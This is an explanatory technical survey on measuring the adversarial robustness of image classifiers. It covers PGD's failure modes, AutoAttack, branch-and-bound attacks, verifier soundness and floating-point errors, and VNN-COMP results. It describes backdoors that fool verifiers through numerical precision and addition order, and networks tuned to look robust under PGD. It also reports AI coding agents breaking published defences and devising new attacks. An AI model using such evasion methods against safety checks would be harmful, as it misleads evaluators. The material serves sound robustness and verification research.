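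Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 network whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel. Their improved version of PGD, run on the cross-entropy loss, left the network's accuracy at 79.67%, barely below the 81.30% on unperturbed images. Other attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant before computing the loss alone made ordinary PGD much more effective.

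An attack can instead maximise the negative of the margin, which is positive when the network misclassifies the image. Croce and Hein also propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores so that rescaling the scores has no effect. The choice of loss matters even for networks whose gradients have not vanished. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, ran PGD for 100 steps on one of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. Its accuracy under attack was 74.96% with cross-entropy and 69.52% with the margin.

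### A toy miss

A one-input network shows how PGD can miss an adversarial example that is easy to find by hand. Let x range from −1 to 1, with the unperturbed input at 0 and the margin

m(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(10x − 9.2)

The ReLU unit is off until x reaches 0.92, so at x = 0 the margin is 0.5 and its gradient is zero. PGD started there never moves, even though the network misclassifies the input at x = 1, where the margin is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3.

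A random start helps if it lands above 0.92, where the margin falls as x rises. From 0.93, for example, a step of 0.1 leads to 1.03, and the projection returns it to 1, where the attack succeeds. The interval from 0.92 to 1 covers 4% of the range, which has length 2, so 20 uniform random starts all miss it with probability 0.96²⁰, or about 0.44. With 100 starts, the probability is about 0.02.

The gradient still makes each start more useful than a random guess. Only points above 0.97, 1.5% of the range, are misclassified, so 100 random guesses without gradient steps would all fail with probability 0.22. But restarts quickly become less effective as the number of inputs grows. If x is replaced by the smaller of two inputs, both must start above 0.92. This happens 0.16% of the time, so all 100 starts fail with probability 0.85.

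### Why gradient attacks miss examples

In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) traced overestimates of accuracy under attack to three causes, which they found in conventionally trained networks as well as in defences that hide their gradients.

One reason PGD can miss adversarial examples is that the loss is close to zero. Large weights contribute to this by widening the gaps between scores, and ordinary training without regularisation does nothing to keep the weights small. The best remedy tested was to compute the loss with the second most likely class as the attack's target. For one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 4/255, this lowered accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%.

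Another cause is that ReLU and max-pooling units are not smooth. A gradient describes the network only for the units' current states, and a perturbation can change those states. In one network, a single FGSM step at ε = 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units and 20.60% of the max-pooling units. Lee and Chandrakasan therefore replace these units with smooth functions when computing the gradient, for example replacing ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eᶻ). In the toy network, this changes the slope at x = 0 from zero to about −0.001. PGD uses only the slope's sign, so it now moves right and reaches x = 1 from any starting point. The substitute cannot produce a false success, because the attack still tests its final point on the original network.

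Attacks on some networks need more steps. A network trained with excessive weight decay (a penalty on large weights) kept 7.11% accuracy under five-step PGD, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without regularisation. With 100 steps, the apparent advantage disappeared, and accuracy fell below 0.1%.

Such misses can distort comparisons between networks. In one test under the ℓ2 norm, a network 16 times as wide as another appeared 10.14 percentage points more robust under PGD. The gap fell to 0.41 points after Lee and Chandrakasan corrected the attack for zero loss and non-smooth units.

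They also attacked four networks trained with the method of Wong and Kolter, for which Tjeng and colleagues' verifier gives tight lower bounds. The corrections lowered accuracy under attack by 0.58 to 1.61 points. For a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, it fell from 23.49% to 22.86%, which is 0.46 points above the certified accuracy of 22.40%. On an MNIST network whose exact robust accuracy was known, the corrected attack still missed some adversarial examples, so there are other causes besides these three.

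### AutoAttack

PGD's result depends on its step size, number of steps and loss, and researchers who choose these badly will overestimate the robustness of their defence. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove these choices. It builds on Auto-PGD (APGD), which starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps increased the loss, or the best loss has stalled, APGD halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

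AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, aiming at any wrong class
- APGD on a version of the DLR loss, aiming in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, also with nine target classes
- Square Attack, which tries random changes, without using gradients, for up to 5,000 queries

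The four attacks fail on different networks. Croce and Hein's results for four CIFAR-10 defences, at a radius of about 8/255, include some dramatic failures (all figures are accuracies in per cent):

| Defence | Unperturbed | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Carmon et al. | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
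| Atzmon et al. | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao et al. | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Pang et al. | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

On the network of Xiao et al., FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack did better than every gradient-based attack. An attack with access to the weights should do better than one that uses only the outputs, so when it does worse, the gradients are probably misleading.

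AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic networks. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them and 30 points for 8. For the one exception, the original evaluation used 180 restarts of PGD with 200 steps each and found an accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack did. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it finds every adversarial example.

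### Counterexamples from branch and bound

Verifiers can also lower the upper bound by finding counterexamples. When a relaxation gives a negative lower bound on the margin, some point in B(x) attains that bound in the relaxation. The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) runs the actual network on that point to check whether the network misclassifies it.

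This works immediately on the toy network. The ReLU's input lies between −19.2 and 0.8, so the upper line of the triangle is 0.4x + 0.4. The relaxed margin is then 0.1 − 0.4x, which is smallest at x = 1. The network's actual margin there is −0.3, so x = 1 is an adversarial example. The zero gradient at x = 0 doesn't matter, because the relaxation covers the whole range of x.

If the network classifies the point correctly, the verifier splits the problem and tries points obtained from the tighter relaxations. It can also run ordinary attacks alongside the proof search. The verifier in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* does this by repeating a momentum version of FGSM under many settings. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) combines PGD with the branch-and-bound attack of the MN-BaB verifier, and finds the combination slightly stronger than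 AutoAttack on networks trained with certified training methods.

A search designed for proofs is not ideal for finding counterexamples, though. Verifiers usually split the subproblem with the worst bound first, which spreads the work over many shallow subproblems. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, go deep instead, because an adversarial example corresponds to one complete pattern of on and off units. Their BaB-Attack proceeds as follows:

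1. Run cheap attacks and keep the near misses, points where the margin is positive but small.
2. Split on several units at once and bound all the resulting subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor.
3. Discard every subproblem with a positive bound.
4. Choose some of the rest at random, favouring the most negative bounds, and split those further.
5. Give the most promising subproblems to an exact solver, which now has far fewer units to decide.

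In parallel, another search starts from the near misses. It fixes most units in the state they have at a near miss and lets the solver vary the rest.

In the talk *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang describes testing BaB-Attack on inputs that no verifier had proved robust and that had survived both AutoAttack and 500 restarts of 1,000-step PGD. BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for some of them, so even 500 failed restarts are weak evidence that an input is robust. Because BaB-Attack takes more computation than PGD or AutoAttack, it is best suited to inputs that remain undecided after both.

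### Which inputs count as broken

An input counts as broken if any attack breaks it. For the network of Xiao et al., the average of the four separate accuracies is 43.0% and the lowest is 20.44%. Both are valid upper bounds, but combining the attacks input by input gives 18.50%, because the attacks succeed on different images. As with verifiers, running the fast attacks first and the slow ones only on inputs that are still unbroken saves time.

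Before counting a success, the evaluator should use code separate from the attack's to check that the saved x′ has valid pixel values, lies within ε of x, and is misclassified by the network with all its preprocessing in place.

Some attacks often return points that fail the distance check. FAB minimises the size of the perturbation, but the smallest one it finds may still be larger than ε. De Palma and colleagues describe N-FGSM, a training method that adds random noise of up to 2ε, takes a step of size ε and doesn't project the result, so its examples can lie up to 3ε from the original image. Examples farther than ε from the image are useful for training, but they cannot lower the attack accuracy at radius ε. If a point lies outside the allowed set only because of rounding, the evaluator can clip it and run the network on it again.

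For a fixed deterministic network, test set and perturbation set, a valid counterexample stays valid. Adding attacks can therefore only lower the attack accuracy from all attacks combined or leave it unchanged. A newer attack may still give a higher figure when run alone. On one CIFAR-10 network, Xie and colleagues' newer attack leaves 68.43% of inputs unbroken and AutoAttack leaves 68.06%, so combining their successes would give 68.06% or lower.

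Mangal and colleagues point out that accuracy under attack depends on when it is measured. Certified accuracy limits how far it can fall. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the original paper reported 96.38%, and AutoAttack lowered this to 93.96%. A verifier had already proved 93.32% of the inputs robust, so future attacks can lower the figure by at most 0.64 percentage points.

### Published defences that collapsed

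The largest corrections came from attacks adapted to a particular defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. It reports that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke eight in a single 2018 paper and that Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen in 2020.

Many of these defences had obfuscated gradients, which deprived PGD of a useful direction without removing the adversarial examples. A defence might preprocess each image with a function that has no gradient. Athalye and colleagues got around this by running the real function forwards but replacing it with a similar smooth one when computing gradients. Lee and Chandrakasan later used this technique for ReLU units. Defensive distillation instead hid its gradients by training the network to produce such large gaps between scores that the loss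 was almost zero.

Other defences add randomness, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. An adapted attack averages the gradient over many runs at the same point, and AutoAttack's version for randomised defences uses 20 runs. Croce and Hein tested nine such networks and found a lower accuracy than the published one for all of them, by more than 10 percentage points for seven. One fell from 47.6% to 9.92%. A randomised classifier can give different answers to the same image, so an attack that succeeds once may fail on another run. Croce and Hein therefore average their results over five runs.

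AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of one MNIST defence from a reported 64.25% to zero, finding an adversarial example for every image. Adversarial training held up far better. The robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network by Madry and colleagues, who introduced the PGD version of the method, fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

### Newer attacks and AI agents

AutoAttack remains the standard test. *VanillaBench* (2026) takes the robust accuracies of 186 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. Recent attacks have changed the leaderboard's figures very little. Xie and colleagues tested 29 of RobustBench's top networks with a pair of attacks, one of which maximises the difference between the probabilities of the strongest wrong class and the true class. The pair gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on every network, but only by 0.02 to 0.15 points, and took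 a quarter of the time AutoAttack did.

They also combined 17 attacks on the ten CIFAR-10 networks, which lowered nine of the robust accuracy figures by 0.07 to 0.18 points and the tenth by 0.99, from 68.06% to 67.07%. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports a stronger result than AutoAttack on several robust networks, at more than five times the speed. These small changes suggest that AutoAttack is near the limit of current attacks on adversarially trained networks. The true robust accuracy could still be well below AutoAttack's figures, since the newer attacks also rely mainly on gradients and could miss the same adversarial examples.

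Accuracy measured with a weaker attack can still fall substantially under a stronger one. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, the proposed training method scores 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The drop is larger for diffusion-based purification, a defence that uses an image generator to remove perturbations. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the defence's robustness collapses when the attack uses correct gradients and enough random draws. Earlier evaluations used approximate gradients and too few draws, and *Auto-ART* recommends at least 50.

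Adapting an attack to a new defence has usually required an expert, and researchers are now testing whether AI agents can do it. For image classifiers, the search for adversarial inputs is already automatic. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that simple algorithms such as PGD break defences far more effectively than any human could. The difficult part is getting the defence's code into a form that PGD can use.

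Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark from 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions written for teaching. An agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation limit, and must return perturbed images. It counts as having broken a defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half the unperturbed level. The agent works in four stages, and the best model in the March 2025 version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far on the 51 real implementations:

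| Stage | Implementations completed |
|---|---:|
| Run the defended network on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful FGSM step | 13 |
| Extend this to PGD | 11 |

Most failures came before the attack, in handling awkward preprocessing or functions without gradients. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow. Average accuracy was 85.8% on unperturbed images and 63.5% after the best agent's attacks. The benchmark compares results with unperturbed accuracy rather than the robust accuracy each paper had reported, so it doesn't measure how much the attacks lowered the published figures. Carlini and colleagues also caution that a successful attack doesn't definitively break the original defence, since they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings.

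The success rate rose quickly with newer models. In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations, and that several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the teaching versions. These rates are probably out of date. *Claudini* (2026) reports that, in research on language models, coding agents have since devised attack algorithms that outperform earlier methods.

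## Checking that no certified input can be broken

Certified accuracy is a lower bound only if the verifier is sound, and attack accuracy is an upper bound only if the counterexamples are valid. Checking whether an attack succeeds on any certified input can expose a failure of either condition. If the verifier has proved an input x robust and the attack finds a misclassified x′ in B(x), the two results contradict each other. The verifier may contain an error, the attack may have left the perturbation set, or the two programs may have loaded different versions of the network.

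### Why the totals are not enough

If certified accuracy exceeds attack accuracy, some inputs must be both certified and broken, and the difference gives their minimum number. But such conflicts can also occur when certified accuracy is lower. In the earlier worked example with 1,000 test inputs, attacks broke 230 and a verifier certified 560. Suppose a faulty verifier also certifies 560 inputs, including 40 of the 230 broken ones. Certified accuracy is still 56% and attack accuracy is still 65%, so comparing the totals would not reveal the conflicts.

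Each conflicting input counts toward certified accuracy but not toward attack accuracy, so it reduces the gap by one input. In general,

gap = share of undecided inputs − share of conflicting inputs

The network classifies 880 inputs correctly. The verifier certifies 560 of them and the attacks break 230, but 40 inputs are in both groups, so 560 + 230 − 40 = 750 are settled and 130 are undecided. The gap between the bounds is still 9 percentage points, because 130 − 40 = 90. An evaluator who counted the undecided inputs directly would find 130 instead of the expected 90 and know that something was wrong, but would need the verdicts for each input to find the 40 conflicts.

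Papers usually publish only the totals. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an upper bound from PGD beside the certified accuracy of each verifier, and for one MNIST network both figures are 84.5%. If both tools are correct, every image has been either certified robust or shown not to be. But the figures would also match if the verifier had wrongly certified one image that PGD broke and failed to certify one robust image.

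### Which inputs to test

Skipping the verifier on inputs the attack has already broken saves time but removes most chances of finding an input that is both certified and broken, so the evaluator has to run the verifier on some of them anyway.

The annual verification competition includes such inputs in some of its benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of problems on CIFAR-100 images, about 18% of which have known adversarial examples, kept to catch unsound verifiers. Another benchmark, for vision transformers, excludes every image that PGD could break in 1,000 restarts, and its designers warn that it may therefore not reveal unsoundness.

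An input that an attack breaks easily is a weak test, because even a flawed verifier may return a negative bound when the true margin is far below zero. The evaluator can make the test harder by shrinking the radius until the perturbation set only just contains the adversarial example x′. The input is still not robust at this radius, but the verifier has to detect a much smaller violation. AutoAttack's FAB suits this test well because it minimises the perturbation.

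Passing the test doesn't prove that a verifier is sound. A program that labeled every input robust would pass if the attacks were too weak to break anything. Finding no false proofs among 100 broken inputs is also weak evidence against rare errors, because a verifier that wrongly certified 3% of such inputs would still pass about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### Finding the source of a conflict

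The counterexample is the easiest part to check. After the usual validity checks, the evaluator runs x′ through the exact file that the verifier loaded. If that file classifies x′ correctly, the attack and the verifier probably ran on different networks, perhaps because someone exported the wrong training checkpoint or converted the file incorrectly.

Differences in preprocessing are harder to notice. Many image classifiers subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. If the standard deviation is 0.25, an intended radius of 8/255 on the original pixels becomes 32/255 after preprocessing. A verifier that receives the preprocessed image with a radius of 8/255 covers only changes of up to 2/255 in the original pixels. Its proofs may be correct, but they apply to a much smaller perturbation set than the attack's.

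If x′ lies inside the verifier's own input limits and the verifier's copy of the network misclassifies it, the error is in the proof. For verifiers that compute limits for each unit, the evaluator can run x′ through the network and compare every unit's value with its limits. Sound limits contain every value the unit can take on B(x), so the error begins in the first layer where a value falls outside them. After branch and bound, the comparison should use the limits of the subproblem that contains x′.

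### Rounding, tolerances and approximations

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, while double precision gives 1. A verifier that doesn't account for rounding may compute a slightly positive bound when the true margin is slightly negative. Verifiers can avoid this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up.

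Verifiers that call an optimisation solver have another source of error. Solvers accept small violations of the constraints, often around 10⁻⁶, and a later weight of a million can turn such a violation into an error of 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) tests eight verifier configurations against a 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues that exploits numerical errors in solvers. The attack fooled three, all of which use optimisation in some form. One was MIPVerify, the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues that settled every image for the MNIST classifier described earlier. The attack uses a specially constructed network, so its success is little reason to doubt the result for an ordinarily trained one, but it shows that a "complete" verifier can return a false proof.

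Lipschitz certificates can fail because of approximations in the network's layers. Some networks use orthogonal layers, which preserve distances, to keep the whole network's Lipschitz constant at or below 1. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that two leading designs construct these layers by iterative approximation. One cuts off an infinite series, and earlier work found that the resulting layer may stretch distances. The other uses Newton's method, and Lai and colleagues found that its layers could lose orthogonality even in double precision. If each of 20 layers stretched distances by 1%, the Lipschitz constant could reach 1.01²⁰, or about 1.22, and a certificate that assumed a constant of 1 could overstate the safe radius by 22%.

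Their own layer computes an orthogonal matrix directly from a matrix V of trainable weights:

W = I − 2P, where P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

P is symmetric and P² = P, so WᵀW = I − 4P + 4P² = I. This removes the approximation error but not the rounding error.

### Networks that compute differently once deployed

Even a verifier that handles its own rounding correctly usually proves results only for the network in exact arithmetic. The deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, so its outputs can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which covers every output the deployed network can produce.

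They prove that the first does not imply the second, using only a sum of constants. If the hardware may add the numbers in any order, interval arithmetic gives limits that, for some inputs and some orders, exclude a value the hardware can produce. This is true under any fixed rounding rule of the standard floating-point format. CROWN reduces to interval arithmetic for a plain sum, so it has the same weakness.

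One of their constructions adds 512 ones, then ω, then −ω, where ω = 2⁵³, the point above which double precision can no longer represent every whole number. In that order the result is 512, the exact answer, and interval arithmetic gives the limits [512, 512]. If the hardware starts with ω instead, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Interval arithmetic in this second order gives [0, 1024], which contains both results, but a verifier has no general way to know which order to use. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

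Szász and colleagues turned sums like this into backdoors. A linear unit adds up its weights, and the result decides whether the rest of the network behaves normally or misclassifies almost everything. They inserted several versions into an MNIST classifier trained by Wong and Kolter's method, which is 98.11% accurate with the backdoor off and 0.11% accurate with it on. Two of the backdoors respond to numerical precision, one making its network fail in single precision and the other in double. Three more respond to the order of addition, and they tested these in eight environments, combining two software libraries, CPU or GPU, and batches of 1 or 10 images.

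They then ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier should certify none of them.

| Backdoor | Environments that activated it | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision | the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 (the sum above) | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Every configuration detected Order1, whose backdoor is also active in exact arithmetic. In one environment, changing the batch size from 1 to 10 activated it. The results for the precision backdoor and Order2 are the strongest evidence, because verifiers certified networks that failed in a real environment. No configuration detected Order3, but none of the eight environments added the numbers in an order that activated it.

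These backdoors need an attacker who controls the weights and knows something about the deployment. In an ordinary network, changing the order of addition usually shifts the scores only slightly, so mainly inputs with margins close to zero are at risk. An evaluator can report how many certificates have a bound below, say, 10⁻⁴ to show how many proofs might depend on rounding. Running the attacks on the deployed version can reveal failures that don't occur in the exact network.

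A guarantee holds for the deployed network only if the verifier models that network's arithmetic. Szász and colleagues note that interval propagation is sound in practice if the deployment always adds in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rule. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit, as a promising alternative.

### Problems with known answers

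Ordinary software bugs can affect any part of a verifier, and attacks may not find the inputs that expose them. Some benchmarks therefore contain problems whose answers the designers know in advance.

SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed for the 2025 competition, uses networks with planted counterexamples. The designers made some of these counterexamples hard for attacks such as PGD to find. Every problem has a counterexample, so a verifier that certifies any of the problems as robust probably has a bug.

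SAT ReLU, by Edoardo Manino, starts from 100 random logical formulas, 50 of which have a solution. It turns each formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer, much like the NP-hardness proof by Katz and colleagues. The first output reaches 1 at a solution, and the second is positive whenever an input lies between 0 and 1. A valid counterexample needs a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0, so fractional inputs cannot pass as solutions. A verifier is therefore wrong if it certifies a network built from a solvable formula or reports a counterexample for one built from an unsolvable formula.

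Such problems can reveal bugs that no attack would find, but a tool that passes may still fail on a network with different layers or much larger weights.

### Wrong verdicts in the 2025 competition

The 2025 competition deducted 15 times as many points for a wrong answer as it awarded for a correct one, so guessing "robust" raised a score only if the guesses were right more than 93.75% of the time.

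The organisers generally do not know the right answer, so if tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation has to produce a counterexample. The organisers ignore the output the tool reports for the counterexample and recompute it with a standard program. If the counterexample is valid, the tools that claimed a proof are wrong. A false proof therefore goes unpenalised if no tool finds a counterexample. For benchmarks with known answers, the organisers plan to explore using those answers directly in future competitions.

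In 2025 they found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another because of rounding. They therefore scored the competition twice, once accepting only counterexamples that worked exactly in their own environment and once allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The table gives the results for the main set of benchmarks, where a "proof" is a claim that the property holds:

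| Tool | Wrong results, no tolerance | Wrong results, with tolerance | Accepted proofs, no tolerance | Accepted proofs, with tolerance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 810 | 810 |

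The total rises by 433, from 62 to 495. The number of accepted proofs falls by the same amount, so all the additional errors are wrong claims that a property holds. The original 62 may also include claimed violations without a valid counterexample.

SobolBox accounts for 437 of the 495. It samples the input region instead of bounding the network over all of it, and its developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". A certified accuracy based on them would not be a lower bound. NNV also offers a method with only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain some of its errors.

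The other 58 wrong results are harder to interpret. Seven appear even without the tolerance. The remaining 51 depend on counterexamples that the stricter rule rejected. Some of these may fall short of a real violation by less than a millionth, in which case the tool may be right about the exact network. A proof that changes status at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is still too fragile for an evaluator to count without a note.

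α,β-CROWN had no wrong results under either rule, which is good evidence for its reliability on these problems. Still, the precision and Order3 backdoors fooled β-CROWN, one of its main components, so a clean competition record does not establish practical soundness. The organisers' longer-term goal is to require tools to output proofs, which a separate program could then check.

### A possible conflict between two papers

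Published figures for one small MNIST network appear to contain a conflict of this kind. In their 2025 paper on SDP-CROWN, Chiu and colleagues tested the network on the first 200 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0. The semidefinite verifier BM-Full certified 53% of them, and PGD gave an upper bound of 54%, so the totals were consistent. The 2026 paper on affine-image propagation, which shares three of its four authors with the earlier one, gives a PGD bound of only 50.5%, below the 53% certified in 2025.

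The network and radius appear to be the same. The later paper takes its networks, radii and experimental settings from the earlier one. The architecture and the accuracy of 79% on unperturbed images match, as do the certified accuracies of three other verifiers. The PGD bounds are also identical for seven of the other eight networks the papers share, which suggests the images are the same too.

If they are, BM-Full certified 106 images and only 101 survived the later attack, so at least five images must be both certified and broken. Either BM-Full certified images that are not robust, or the later attack counted invalid counterexamples. The totals don't show which, but anyone with the saved images could find out by checking that each x′ lies within distance 1 of the original and running the network on it.

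The method behind BM-Full comes from Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*. For each rival class, an optimiser produces a number z₀ and a matrix S, and the method computes

margin ≥ z₀ + R² · min(0, smallest eigenvalue of S)

This bound holds even if the optimiser stops early, but only if R is large enough to cover the values in the relaxed problem. The eigenvalue must also be accurate. If R² were 10,000, an error of 10⁻⁵ in the eigenvalue would shift the bound by 0.1. BM-Full gets its limits on each unit from a linear-programming solver, so solver errors could affect the bound too. Any of these problems could produce a false certificate, though there is no direct evidence that one did.

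The 2026 paper's own verifier certifies 49.5% of the images. If that result and the new attack are both correct, true robust accuracy lies between 49.5% and 50.5%, and the 53% from BM-Full is not a valid lower bound.

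## What the gap consists of where the true value is known

Some undecided inputs are robust, but the verifier could not prove it. The others have an adversarial example that the attacks did not find. With the marks from the first section (cᵢ for proved, rᵢ for robust, aᵢ for unbroken), each input's contribution to the gap splits in two:

aᵢ − cᵢ = (rᵢ − cᵢ) + (aᵢ − rᵢ)

Averaging over the test set gives

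gap = (true robust accuracy − certified accuracy) + (attack accuracy − true robust accuracy)

The gap is the share of inputs that are robust but that the verifier is too loose to certify, plus the share that are not robust but on which the attack failed. The two bounds give only this sum, so splitting it exactly requires the true robust accuracy. Researchers have computed this accuracy for some small image classifiers, using a complete verifier, and for text classifiers whose allowed changes they can list in full.

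### An exact encoding of the network

Tjeng and colleagues turn each robustness question into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU unit with input z between l and u and output v, they add a switch a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

v ≥ 0

v ≥ z

v ≤ u · a

v ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force v to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force v to equal z. The constraints therefore describe the unit exactly. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, one upper limit on v would rise with a and the other would fall. The largest possible v would be where they meet, at a = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives v = u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper line of the triangle relaxation. The exact encoding therefore differs from the triangle only in requiring a to be 0 or 1.

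The solver searches B(x) for an adversarial example by a form of branch and bound that fixes switches and solves a linear program at each step. Tjeng and colleagues stopped it after 1,200 seconds per image.

Much of the speed comes from removing the switches for stable units, which don't need them, before the search starts. The verifier first computes interval limits, then solves linear programs only for units that the intervals leave unstable. It also drops any rival class that cannot have the highest score. The speed depends on computing the limits over B(x). When Tjeng and colleagues computed them over all valid images instead, the average time on one network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds and 0.47% of images timed out.

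The size of the gap also depends on the solver. The verifier determined the same network's exact error, 4.38%, with the commercial solver Gurobi, but could only place it between 3.50% and 7.30% with the open-source solver GLPK. PGD alone had already shown that the error was at least 4.11%.

### Splitting five gaps

Tjeng and colleagues tested eleven networks and settled every test image for five of them, all MNIST classifiers. Four share a convolutional architecture with 4,804 ReLU units but were trained separately with Wong and Kolter's bound, each at the radius shown below. The fifth, trained adversarially, is a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units. Verifying all 10,000 test images took roughly 10 hours on eight processors for networks like these.

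The table compares the exact error with the two bounds available before, from PGD and from earlier verifiers. All figures except ε are percentages.

| Network | ε | PGD error | Exact error | No earlier certificate | Old gap | Attack's share of gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 5.82 | 1.71 | 16 |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 17.50 | 7.96 | 14 |
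| Convolutional | 0.3 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 35.03 | 12.33 | 25 |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 62.49 | 23.27 | 42 |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 9.03 | 9.74 | 15.41 | 6.38 | 11 |

At ε = 0.1, the earlier tools left 171 images undecided for the convolutional network, of which 144 were robust and 27 were not. At ε = 0.4, they left 2,327 undecided, of which 1,351 were robust and 976 were not. Verifier looseness accounts for more than half of every gap in the table, but treating the undecided images as robust could still seriously overstate robust accuracy. At ε = 0.4, attack accuracy was 60.78%, while true robust accuracy was 51.02%.

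The attack's share of a gap also depends on the verifier, so it helps to look at each tool's failure rate separately. Both tools failed more often as the radius ε grew. Among images that the convolutional networks classified correctly but not robustly, PGD missed 11% at ε = 0.1, 18% at 0.2, 21% at 0.3 and 43% at 0.4. Among robust images, the earlier verifier failed to certify 1.5%, 7.6%, 12% and 26% at the same radii.

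Tjeng and colleagues grouped the non-robust images by the exact distance to their nearest adversarial example and ran PGD from one random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have many adversarial examples at distances just under ε, so that it would look robust under PGD.

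A stronger attack misses fewer images, so its misses make up less of the gap. For a larger convolutional network with 48,064 ReLU units, Tjeng and colleagues showed that the true error at ε = 0.3 was between 24.12% and 24.19%. Their PGD attack had found an error of 19.70%. On the same network, Lee and Chandrakasan's attack found 21.04% with five random starts and 22.65% after they corrected for near-zero loss and non-smooth units. The error that the attack missed therefore fell from about 4.4 percentage points to 1.5. An earlier certificate had left 41.98% of images unproved, and the attack's share of the gap between that figure and the error it found fell from about 20% to 8%.

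They also computed a network's exact accuracy at ε = 0.4, which was 52.40%. PGD gave 54.96% and the corrected attack gave 54.09%, so even the better attack missed 1.69% of the test images. This is far less than the 9.76% in the table at the same radius, though that figure is for a different network.

### Gaps that can only be partly split

The SDP-trained MNIST network of Raghunathan and colleagues has only 500 ReLU units, but it was the hardest of the eleven networks for Tjeng and colleagues to verify. On an average image, 298 of its units were unstable, and the verifier could not rule out any incorrect digit in advance. The verifier timed out on 1,645 of the 10,000 images, which left the true error between 14.36% and 30.81%.

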